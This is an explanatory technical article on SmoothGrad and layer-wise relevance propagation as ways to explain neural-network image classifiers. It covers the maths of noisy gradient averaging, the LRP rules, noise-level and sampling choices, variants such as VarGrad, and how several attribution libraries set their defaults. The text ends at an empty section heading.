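# SmoothGrad: averaging saliency maps over noisy inputs, alone and with layer-wise relevance propagation

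## Gradient maps, relevance propagation and the noise in heatmaps

SmoothGrad is a method for explaining the output of a neural network, most often an image classifier. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, computes the derivatives of the network's output for each copy and averages the results. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *SmoothGrad* because the same derivatives, computed once at the original image, make pictures so speckled that they are hard to read.

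SmoothGrad produces an attribution map, which scores how much each input value mattered to a chosen output. A heatmap is this map drawn in colour. Two years before SmoothGrad, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presented another way to make one, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input value has a share. Software can combine the two methods by running LRP as a gradient computation with altered backward rules and averaging the results over noisy copies of the input. Whether the combination is worth the extra computation depends on what is wrong with a plain gradient and how much of that LRP already corrects.

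### The gradient map

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $f(x)$ be the score of one chosen class for the input $x$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three per pixel. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, one per input value. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train the network, computes all of them in one backward pass. Arranged in the shape of the image, these derivatives form the gradient map, also called a saliency map or sensitivity map. A large entry means that a tiny change to that input value would change the class score a lot.

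*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, classes the gradient as the first-order Taylor coefficient of $f$ at $x$, which is the slope of the flat surface that best fits the function at that point. The gradient describes the function only for tiny changes to $x$, and its entries need not add up to the score.

The gradient also leaves out how much each input contributes to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a linear model that forecasts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the amounts, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the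 first supplies 105,000 of the forecast 115,000 dollars and the second supplies 10,000, the reverse of the gradient's ranking.

Each of those amounts is a derivative multiplied by its input value, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. For a neural network, this product is called gradient times input. The gradient alone measures the output's sensitivity to an input value, whereas the product measures that value's contribution relative to an input of zero. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues criticize sensitivity as an explanation even for linear models, because the map is the same for every input, its values do not sum to the output, and its signs do not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

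Multiplying the gradient by the image to measure each pixel's contribution has two drawbacks. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as zero, a map of a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The multiplication also adds the image's own edges to the map, so some of the extra sharpness may come from the photograph rather than the network.

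In most networks the products do not sum exactly to the score, but they do in networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and have no bias terms (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums). Nearly all the networks in this literature use ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$. Without biases, scaling the input of a ReLU network by any positive $k$ scales the output by $k$ as well, so $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$, at $k = 1$, gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i = f(x)$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) includes this proof and its extension to networks with biases, where the biases account for part of the output.

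### Why raw maps look noisy

For a given input, each ReLU in a network is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function with a constant gradient. When the input changes enough to switch a ReLU, the network becomes a different linear function. The score is continuous at the switch, but its derivatives jump. For example, two ReLUs can compute $\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.01)$. This function equals 0.005 at both $x = 0.005$ and $x = 0.015$, but its slope is $+1$ at the first point and $-1$ at the second.

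Adding layers creates more borders, and the gradients at nearby inputs become less similar. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in a network with one input, one output, 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between $-2$ and 2. With one hidden layer, the plot of derivative against input resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which the derivative at one input is no guide to the derivative at the next, and they called these gradients shattered.

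Their explanation comes from counting paths. The derivative is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every neuron along it is on. Suppose each input turns on half the neurons in each layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons on in common, as they would if independent coin flips decided which neurons were on. Then half the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other, so the correlation between the two gradients halves at every layer. After $L$ layers it is $1/2^L$, which is about one in 17 million for 24 layers.

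How fast the correlation falls depends on the architecture. In residual networks each block adds its output to its own input, and this skip connection keeps many paths in common. Balduzzi and colleagues show that with batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard spread, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. In their model, the correlation for a 100-layer residual network is 0.1, or 0.7 if the designer also shrinks each block's output tenfold.

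All of this describes untrained networks with random weights. According to the same paper, shattering should lessen as training proceeds. There is less evidence from trained networks, but it also suggests that gradients can vary sharply between similar inputs. Smilkov and colleagues interpolated linearly between an image and a copy with imperceptible added noise (standard deviation 0.01). The classifier labelled every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed markedly, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues fed VGG-16, a widely used image classifier from 2014, successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did.

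These findings don't directly explain the speckle in a heatmap, because shattering concerns how one derivative varies across many inputs, while speckle is the difference between many derivatives at one input. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that if every pixel's derivative fluctuates rapidly as the image changes, a single map shows each derivative at an arbitrary point in its fluctuation, so neighbouring pixels get different values. This is plausible, but they allowed for other causes.

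A noisy map is still correct in the sense that each entry is the exact derivative at that point, and pixels scattered across the image may really be central to the network's output. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) lend this some support in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They write that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes do rely on individual pixels, and that methods that smooth the explanation by substituting a simpler model lose some faithfulness, the match between a map and what changes the model's output. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes learned features or comes from the limits of the method. Averaging over nearby inputs gives a better summary than any single gradient if the fluctuations are incidental, but a less accurate account of the network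 if it depends on them.

### Saturation

Gradients have another fault, called saturation, which can occur without any noise. A feature may matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero because the function has levelled off. For example, $\min(x, 1)$ rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so its derivative at $x = 3$ is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

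*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a small network in which both inputs are $-1$ and the output is 0.1. The output would be 0.5 if both inputs were zero, so the inputs made a difference. But the ReLU between the inputs and the output is off, so both derivatives are exactly zero, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives zero.

In a less artificial case, they trained a network to detect whether two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, were both present in a DNA sequence. In the sequence they plot, gradient times input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

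Averaging over nearby inputs can stabilize erratic scores, but it does little for an input in the middle of a plateau wider than the noise. Such saturation was one reason researchers sought methods, including LRP, that estimate a feature's whole contribution instead of its local slope.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the class score $f(x)$ as the relevance of the output neuron. It distributes each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, and each of those sums the relevance it receives from the layer above. This repeats layer by layer down to the input. Bach and colleagues defined the method by conservation, the constraint that the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the scores in the final heatmap sum to $f(x)$.

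The same paper shows with a counterexample that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. One could divide a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The total would be right, but every input would get the same sign as the prediction, and the map would not show evidence against the class. Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on the rule, the formula that sets each input's share within a layer.

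Let $a_j$ be the activation of a lower neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight from it to an upper neuron $k$, and $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ its contribution to the sum $z_k = \sum_j z_{jk}$ inside neuron $k$. A bias counts as one more input with activation 1, except in the flat and box rules, which leave it out. A superscript plus sets negative values to zero, and a superscript minus sets positive values to zero. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, a page of software documentation, lists the formulas in similar notation. The third column of the table applies the formulas to one neuron with input activations (1, 2), weights (3, −1), no bias and an incoming relevance of 1. Its inputs contribute 3 and −2, which sum to 1.

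| Rule | Fraction of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to input $j$ | Result for the example neuron | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{z_k}$ | (3, −2) | Layers nearest the output |
| Epsilon | $\dfrac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}$ | (2.4, −1.6) with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Fully connected layers and the top convolutions |
| Gamma | $\dfrac{a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l(w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)}$ | (1.5, −0.5) with $\gamma = 1$ | Lower convolutions |
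| Z-plus | $\dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_l z_{lk}^+}$ | (1, 0) | Convolutions |
| Alpha-beta | $\alpha\dfrac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_l z_{lk}^+} - \beta\dfrac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_l z_{lk}^-}$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ | (2, −1) with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Convolutions |
| Flat | $\dfrac{1}{n}$ for $n$ inputs | (0.5, 0.5) | First layer or layers |
| Box | $\dfrac{a_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - h_i w_{ik}^-)}$ | (0.75, 0.25) with bounds $l = 0$, $h = 3$ | First layer, for pixels |

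The 0-rule divides relevance in exact proportion to the contributions in the forward pass. In the example, it splits a relevance of 1 into 3 and −2, both larger than 1 in magnitude, because the two contributions partly cancel. If they cancel completely, the denominator is zero and the rule is undefined.

The epsilon rule removes that problem by adding a small constant, $\varepsilon$, to the denominator, but relevance is then no longer strictly conserved. The example neuron passes on 0.8 of its relevance and loses 0.2. Where contributions are weak or contradictory, $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator and most of the relevance disappears, which usefully makes the map sparser.

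The gamma rule favours positive contributions by enlarging positive weights. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, the contributions become 6 and −2, and dividing each by their sum, 4, gives 1.5 and −0.5. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the rule approaches the z-plus rule, which drops negative contributions and has no parameter to tune. The alpha-beta rule keeps both signs but fixes their totals. When a neuron has contributions of both signs, the positive ones together get $\alpha$ times its relevance and the negative ones $-\beta$ times, however strong each side was. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, it is the z-plus rule. Authors differ on the sign of $\beta$. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\beta$ is negative where the table's is positive.

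The flat and box rules are for the bottom of the network. The flat rule ignores activations and weights and spreads relevance evenly over the patch of the image that a neuron covers, which deliberately lowers the map's resolution. It is useless in a fully connected layer, where every neuron covers the whole input. The box rule is for inputs with known limits, such as pixels. It measures each input from the end of its range that would make the neuron's sum lowest. The second input in the example has a negative weight and a value of 2 out of a possible 3, so it gets a positive share because a value of 3 would have lowered the sum further. For inputs without limits, the related w² rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

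### The 0-rule and the gradient

In a bias-free ReLU network, LRP with the 0-rule in every layer gives exactly gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this by showing that the denominators cancel from one layer to the next.

Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the derivative is 1. The 0-rule then gives the layer below

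$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{a_k}{z_k}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

The ratio $a_k/z_k$ is 1 when neuron $k$ is on, because then $a_k = z_k$, and 0 when it is off, because then $a_k = 0$. These values are the derivative of the ReLU, so the sum on the right is the chain rule and equals $\partial f/\partial a_j$. The same relation therefore holds one layer down, and repeating the argument down to the input gives $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Gradient times input also sums to $f(x)$ in a bias-free ReLU network, as conservation requires of the relevances.

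The result also covers networks with biases, if the biases stay in the denominators and absorb their share of the relevance. Ancona and colleagues extend the argument to other activation functions by replacing the derivative with the ratio of a neuron's output to its weighted sum. For the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when the sum is zero, this ratio becomes very large near zero, and LRP with a small epsilon failed to give meaningful maps in their tests.

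So the 0-rule, applied at every layer, inherits everything in the gradient, including its jumps and saturation. When a neuron crosses from just off to just on, the factor multiplying its whole branch of the backward pass jumps from 0 to 1. Saturation occurs because a ReLU that is off passes no relevance.

The other rules soften the jump. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites the epsilon rule as gradient backpropagation in which an attenuated step replaces the ReLU's on-off derivative. An active neuron passes on the fraction $z_k/(z_k + \varepsilon)$, which is 0.8 for the example neuron and shrinks towards zero as the neuron approaches its switching point. Under the gamma rule, relevance also fades out instead of cutting off, because when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly balance, its activation is close to zero but the rule's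 denominator is not. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues describe the gamma rule as a smoothed version of the chain rule that needs only one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs many. They also note that the gamma rule biases the result towards positive values.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used the same rule in every layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the problems this causes by explaining VGG-16's output for a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, once for each class. The 0-rule gave intricate, speckled maps, which are characteristic of shattered gradients. The alpha-beta rule gave clean maps, but they were nearly the same for the cat and the dog. This rule follows whatever activates neurons, so it tends to highlight the same features whichever class is being explained.

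The remedy is to assign rules to layers by position. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) calls such an assignment a composite. For an image classifier, the fully connected layers near the output usually get the epsilon rule or the 0-rule. Few nonlinearities lie above these layers, so the gradient there is still orderly, and signed relevance keeps the classes distinct. The convolutional layers below get the gamma, alpha-beta or z-plus rule. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues argue that after so many stacked layers, the separate positive or negative effect of each pixel is hard to establish, and that crediting groups of pixels together is more practical. These three rules assume that a layer's inputs are not negative. This holds after a ReLU but often fails for pixel values that preprocessing has centred on zero,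 so the first layer gets the flat or box rule instead.

The same chapter gives a theoretical reason for the choice. Most of the rules correspond to a Taylor expansion of a single neuron around a reference point in its input space. For the 0-rule, this point is the origin, which is far from the actual activations, so the comparison brings in irrelevant factors. The epsilon and gamma rules use reference points closer to the activations. The alpha-beta rule can be derived this way only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

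The theory narrows the choice of rules and parameters but does not determine it. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional network for text. On a network that answers questions about images, using the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ throughout the image-processing part worked better than a mixture of rules. They suggest trying that setting first on an unfamiliar ReLU network, then searching over rules and parameters if the user has an objective measure of explanation quality.

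## How SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies

The epsilon and gamma rules of LRP soften the gradient's jumps by changing the backward pass. SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass as it is and changes the input. Smilkov and colleagues defined it as the average

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient map of the chosen class score, $n$ is the number of iterations, and each $\varepsilon_k$ is an array of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The identity matrix $I$ means that the noise is drawn independently for each input value. SmoothGrad does not require retraining the network.

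### The procedure

1. Choose the class score to explain, usually the one before softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Set the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the iteration count $n$.
3. Draw $n$ noise arrays and add each one to the original image, which gives $n$ noisy copies.
4. For each copy, run a forward pass to compute the score and a backward pass to compute its gradient.
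5. Add up the $n$ gradients and divide by $n$.
6. Turn the result into a heatmap.

The gradients all have to be for the same class, because the network may classify some noisy copies differently from the original. If the user of MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, does not specify a class, the code computes the gradient for the top-scoring class of each noisy copy, so the average can mix gradients of different classes.

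Steps 3 to 5 work for any attribution map. Smilkov and colleagues also applied them to integrated gradients, which sum gradients along a path from a reference image to the input, and to guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applies them to maps of how the pixels of a training image influenced the prediction for a test image.

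### The reason for averaging

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the speckle in a gradient map comes from incidental fluctuations in the derivatives. If so, a local average of the gradient describes the network better than the gradient at a single point. Computing that average exactly is intractable for an input with so many dimensions, so they estimated it from random samples.

Their evidence was the plot of one pixel's derivatives between an image and an imperceptibly noisy copy. The plot covers only one pixel, one image and one random direction, so it illustrates the conjecture without testing it. It also uses much less noise than the method does. The copy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is 1 percent of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent, which is plainly visible.

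The two-ReLU function $\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.01)$ illustrates the effect of averaging at different scales. Its slope is 0 below $x = 0$, $+1$ between 0 and 0.01, and $-1$ above 0.01. The table gives the slope averaged over Gaussian noise, with unlimited samples, at two points, one where the slope without noise is $+1$ and one where it is $-1$.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average slope at $x = 0.005$ | Average slope at $x = 0.015$ |
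|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | +0.07 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | −0.44 | −0.48 |

With the smallest noise, no copy crosses a point where a ReLU switches, so every copy has the same slope and averaging changes nothing. With the largest noise, the average slopes at the two neighbouring points are nearly equal, as they should be if the bump between them is incidental. But the average at 0.005 is now negative even though the function is rising there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the choice of $\sigma$ as a trade-off between locality and stability.

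### Noise level

A given standard deviation means different things for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 255. Smilkov and colleagues therefore express it as a fraction of the input's range, the noise level:

$$\text{noise level} = \frac{\sigma}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}.$$

The conversion takes care because most image classifiers do not receive raw pixels. A common preprocessing step for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. The means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The lowest possible value is $-0.485/0.229 = -2.12$, for a pixel with no red, and the highest is $(1 - 0.406)/0.225 = 2.64$, for a pixel with full blue. An image that uses the full pixel range therefore spans 4.76, and a noise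 level of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 0.476. In the original pixels, this is about 27 of 255 grey levels, slightly more than a tenth because the lowest and highest values come from different channels.

Implementations usually calculate the range from each input rather than from the data format. MONAI's code, for example, subtracts the smallest value in the image from the largest. At the same noise level, a hazy photograph that uses half the available range gets half as much noise as one that uses all of it, and a single extreme value can increase the noise everywhere. A shared range also works poorly for tables whose columns have different units. For someone aged 40 with an income of 50,000, a noise level of 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 5,000 to both numbers, so the columns need a common scale first.

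If the noise is too weak, the map stays close to the plain gradient and is still speckled. If it is too strong, the copies no longer resemble the image, and the average shows how the network responds to noisy pictures in general. Smilkov and colleagues compared noise levels on five photographs of gazelles, using 50 copies of each, and judged by eye that 10 to 20 percent best balanced a sharp map against the structure of the original image. They added that the ideal level depends on the input. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that this advice comes from qualitative experiments. The range suited one network, Inception v3, and there is no general reason to expect it to suit others.

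*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes a way to choose the noise scale without looking at heatmaps. The experimenters tried a series of scales, measured the entropy of the network's predictions (how evenly it spread probability over the classes) and chose the scale at which the entropy levelled off. This bases the choice on the network's behaviour, but the plateau shows only that more noise no longer makes the predictions less certain, not that the heatmap is correct.

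Even with 10 percent noise, the noisy copies are farther from the original image than one might expect. The length of a noise array is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ input values, and it hardly varies between draws for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values. Every copy therefore lies about a tenth as far from the original as an all-white image lies from an all-black one.

### Iteration count

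SmoothGrad's average is an estimate, so two runs with different random numbers give slightly different maps. If a pixel's derivative has standard deviation $s$ across noisy copies, the standard error of its average over $n$ copies is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Computing the average requires $n$ forward and backward passes, so going from 50 copies to 200 halves the error and quadruples the computation. A graphics processor can process many copies in one batch, which saves time without reducing the amount of arithmetic, but memory limits the batch size.

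Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change in their heatmaps beyond 50 copies, but the underlying values may need more copies to converge. In the experiments for *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, sampling continued until the estimates changed by no more than 0.005, which took an average of 256 samples per image.

The number of copies required for a pixel depends on how much its gradient fluctuates relative to its mean. If the standard deviation is ten times the mean, the error after 50 copies is 1.4 times the mean, so the sign of the average is unreliable. Reducing the error to the size of the mean takes 100 copies, and reducing it to a tenth of the mean takes 10,000. This case may be common, since SmoothGrad is used because gradients fluctuate strongly. Running the method twice with different random seeds and comparing the maps is a simple way to check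 whether there are enough copies.

### Averaging signed values, absolute values or squares

The 2017 formula averages signed gradients, so positive and negative derivatives cancel. Implementations and later papers often use the same name, or a similar one, for averages of other quantities.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, define SmoothGrad-squared, which squares each noisy copy's map before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, introduced it and credit Jaime Smith with the idea. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, write it in a form that shows how the three quantities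 are related:

$$\text{VarGrad} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k)\big)^2}_{\text{SmoothGrad-squared}} - \underbrace{\hat{M}(x)^2}_{\text{SmoothGrad, squared afterwards}}$$

The squares are taken separately for each input value. The table shows the different averages for three invented pixels, each with four noisy copies.

| Derivatives in the four copies | Signed average | Average absolute value | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
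|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, −1, 3, −1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The signed average gives equal importance to the steady pixel and the pixel that alternates between 3 and −1, and none to the pixel that alternates between 2 and −2. Averaging absolute values ranks both fluctuating pixels above the steady one. Squaring does the same and gives extra weight to occasional large derivatives. Unlike SmoothGrad, which measures the average derivative, VarGrad measures how much the derivative varies, so it gives the steady pixel zero. In a linear model, where every derivative is constant, a VarGrad map is zero everywhere, however large the weights are.

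SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad produce similar maps when the signed average is small, because the square of that average, which VarGrad subtracts, is then close to zero. Hooker and colleagues report that this seems to hold for many images. VarGrad also indicates whether $n$ is large enough, since dividing it by $n$ estimates the squared standard error of the SmoothGrad map.

Only the signed average keeps the mathematical link to the gradient of a smoothed function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that taking absolute values before averaging breaks this link. The choice between signed and absolute values therefore affects what the map means as well as how it looks.

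Papers and code use the names SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-squared inconsistently. Hooker and colleagues found that the original open-source code computed SmoothGrad-squared by default, although the 2017 paper does not describe it. The *Saliency Library* from PAIR, the Google research group behind that code, still has the option for magnitudes switched on by default, with a noise level of 0.15 and 25 copies. *NormLime* (2019), which compares explanations of handwritten digits, follows the default and calls the squared formula SmoothGrad. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-squared as the square of the finished signed average, which gives 1, 1 and 0 for the three pixels in the table instead of 1, 5 and 4. This version ranks pixels exactly as the absolute value of ordinary SmoothGrad does, so a ranking test of it provides no evidence about the version that Hooker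 and colleagues defined.

### From numbers to a heatmap

The averaged map still has three signed values per pixel for a colour image, and turning them into one colour involves further choices.

Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute value of the gradients gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They suggest this is because the sign depends on context. For example, brightening a white ball on a dark background raises the "ball" score, while brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers it. MNIST's handwritten digits are always white on black, so the sign is informative and worth keeping. Taking the absolute value after averaging is different from averaging absolute values, because gradients of opposite sign have already cancelled across the noisy copies.

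PAIR's library has one drawing function that adds up the absolute values of a pixel's derivatives across the three colour channels and another that adds up the signed values. If the derivatives are $+2$ for red and $-1$ each for green and blue, the absolute values sum to 4 and the signed values to 0. The signed sum measures the effect of raising all three channels equally, so it misses a pixel whose hue matters but whose brightness does not.

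A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale stretches to fit them, the heatmap can be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives the top 502 or so pixels the same colour, so a reader cannot tell which of them scored highest.

Multiplying the map by the input converts sensitivity to an estimate of contribution, with the drawbacks already described for gradient times input. Pixels with a value of zero vanish from the map, and preprocessing determines which pixels those are. After ImageNet normalisation, zero stands for the average colour, a medium grey, so mid-grey regions vanish instead of black ones. innsight's *SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad×Input* describes an option that multiplies before averaging. This gives the same result as multiplying the finished map by the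 image only if every gradient is multiplied by the clean input rather than the noisy copy.

Capping can create ties between pixels but otherwise keeps their order. The other three choices can change the order, so two heatmaps of the same SmoothGrad result may show different pixels as the most important.

### Software defaults

Five packages with SmoothGrad functions have different default settings. Zennit is Anders and colleagues' PyTorch library for LRP, and Captum is a general attribution library for PyTorch. Xplique works with TensorFlow models, and innsight is an R package. The table lists the defaults from their documentation and source code. The two percentage columns show the resulting noise level for an image that uses its full range, first with pixels from 0 to 1 and then with the ImageNet normalisation.

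| Package | Noise setting | Copies | Noise level, pixels 0 to 1 | Noise level, ImageNet-normalised | Default result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | 0.1, fraction of range | 20 | 10% | 10% | Signed average |
| Captum | 1.0, absolute | 5 | 100% | 21% | Average of the maps from the chosen method |
| MONAI | 0.15, fraction of range | 25 | 15% | 15% | Square root of the summed squares, divided by $n$ |
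| Xplique | 0.2, absolute | 50 | 20% | 4% | Signed average, then the mean over colour channels |
| innsight | 0.1, fraction of range | 50 | 10% | 10% | Signed average |

Captum and Xplique take the standard deviation of the noise as a parameter, so the user has to multiply the desired noise level by the input range. Captum's default of 1.0 is reasonable for normalised photographs, but for pixels between 0 and 1 it adds noise as large as the whole range. Captum also averages only five copies by default, which gives a sampling error about three times that of 50 copies. Xplique's documentation recommends a standard deviation of about 20 percent of the range. Its default of 0.2 matches this only for inputs between 0 and 1, and an ImageNet-normalised image would need 0.95.

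The iteration counts are not quite comparable either. According to Zennit's *Using Attributors*, the first sample is always the original image, so the default of 20 means 19 noisy copies plus the original. With a count of 1, Zennit returns the plain gradient, whereas Captum returns the gradient at one noisy copy.

By default, MONAI returns the square root of the SmoothGrad-squared map, scaled by $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a fixed $n$, this ranks pixels in the same order as SmoothGrad-squared but reduces the contrast between strong and weak ones. The code divides by $n$ after taking the root, which causes the $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling. Maps made with different numbers of noisy copies therefore need rescaling before their values can be compared. Switching off the magnitude option restores the signed average.

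Captum and Xplique offer the variants under separate names. Captum's noise function can wrap any of the library's attribution methods and has settings for SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad. If the wrapped method returns absolute values, the "SmoothGrad" setting averages those. Xplique documents the squared version as a separate method, *Square Grad*, with the same noise and number of copies as the signed version. For VarGrad, Captum divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$ and Xplique divides by $n - 1$. Xplique's values are therefore 25 percent higher with five copies and 2 percent higher with 50, but the order of the pixels is the same.

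## Running SmoothGrad alone or through an LRP composite

In Zennit, a single extra argument switches SmoothGrad from averaging gradients to averaging LRP relevance, because the library runs LRP as a gradient computation.

### Rules, composites, canonizers and attributors

A rule in Zennit changes the backward step of one layer through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs automatically when data or gradients pass through a layer. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, forward hooks keep track of the layer's input and output, and gradient hooks intercept the normal gradient and replace it. For the epsilon rule, the replacement is

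$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{R_k}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}.$$

The hook divides the incoming relevance $R_k$ by the stabilised sum. The layer's ordinary backward step then multiplies by the weights and sums the results, and the hook multiplies each sum by the stored input $a_j$. Take a neuron with inputs (1, 2), weights (3, −1), $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and an incoming relevance of 1. The division gives 1/1.25 = 0.8, multiplying by the weights gives (2.4, −0.8), and multiplying by the inputs gives (2.4, −1.6), as the epsilon rule requires. The output is already relevance, so multiplying it by the image again would be a mistake.

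A composite assigns rules to layers by type, name or position. If several rules match a layer, the first one applies. A layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient, which suits max pooling, where the whole gradient goes to the largest input in each window. Composites can only attach hooks to PyTorch modules, so Zennit needs a model built entirely from modules, including its activation functions.

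Canonizers address a weakness of LRP, which can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one layer computes $h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the next computes $y = h_1 + h_2$, with no ReLU between them. Together they compute $y = 2x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. At $x = (1, 1)$, the z-plus rule applied to a single merged layer gives all the relevance, 2, to $x_1$. Applied to the two layers in turn, it gives 1 to each input, because it drops the negative contribution of $x_2$ through $h_1$, which would have cancelled its positive contribution through $h_2$.

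In a trained network, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each channel, so it often forms a pair of linear layers with the neighbouring convolution. A canonizer temporarily merges the scale and shift into the convolution's weights and biases. For residual networks, Zennit's canonizer also replaces each skip connection with an explicit sum layer, to which a composite can assign a rule. Saving the model's parameters while a canonizer is active stores the altered values.

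The attributor runs the chosen method. Zennit has attributors for the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and occlusion, and each of them accepts a composite.

### SmoothGrad without a composite

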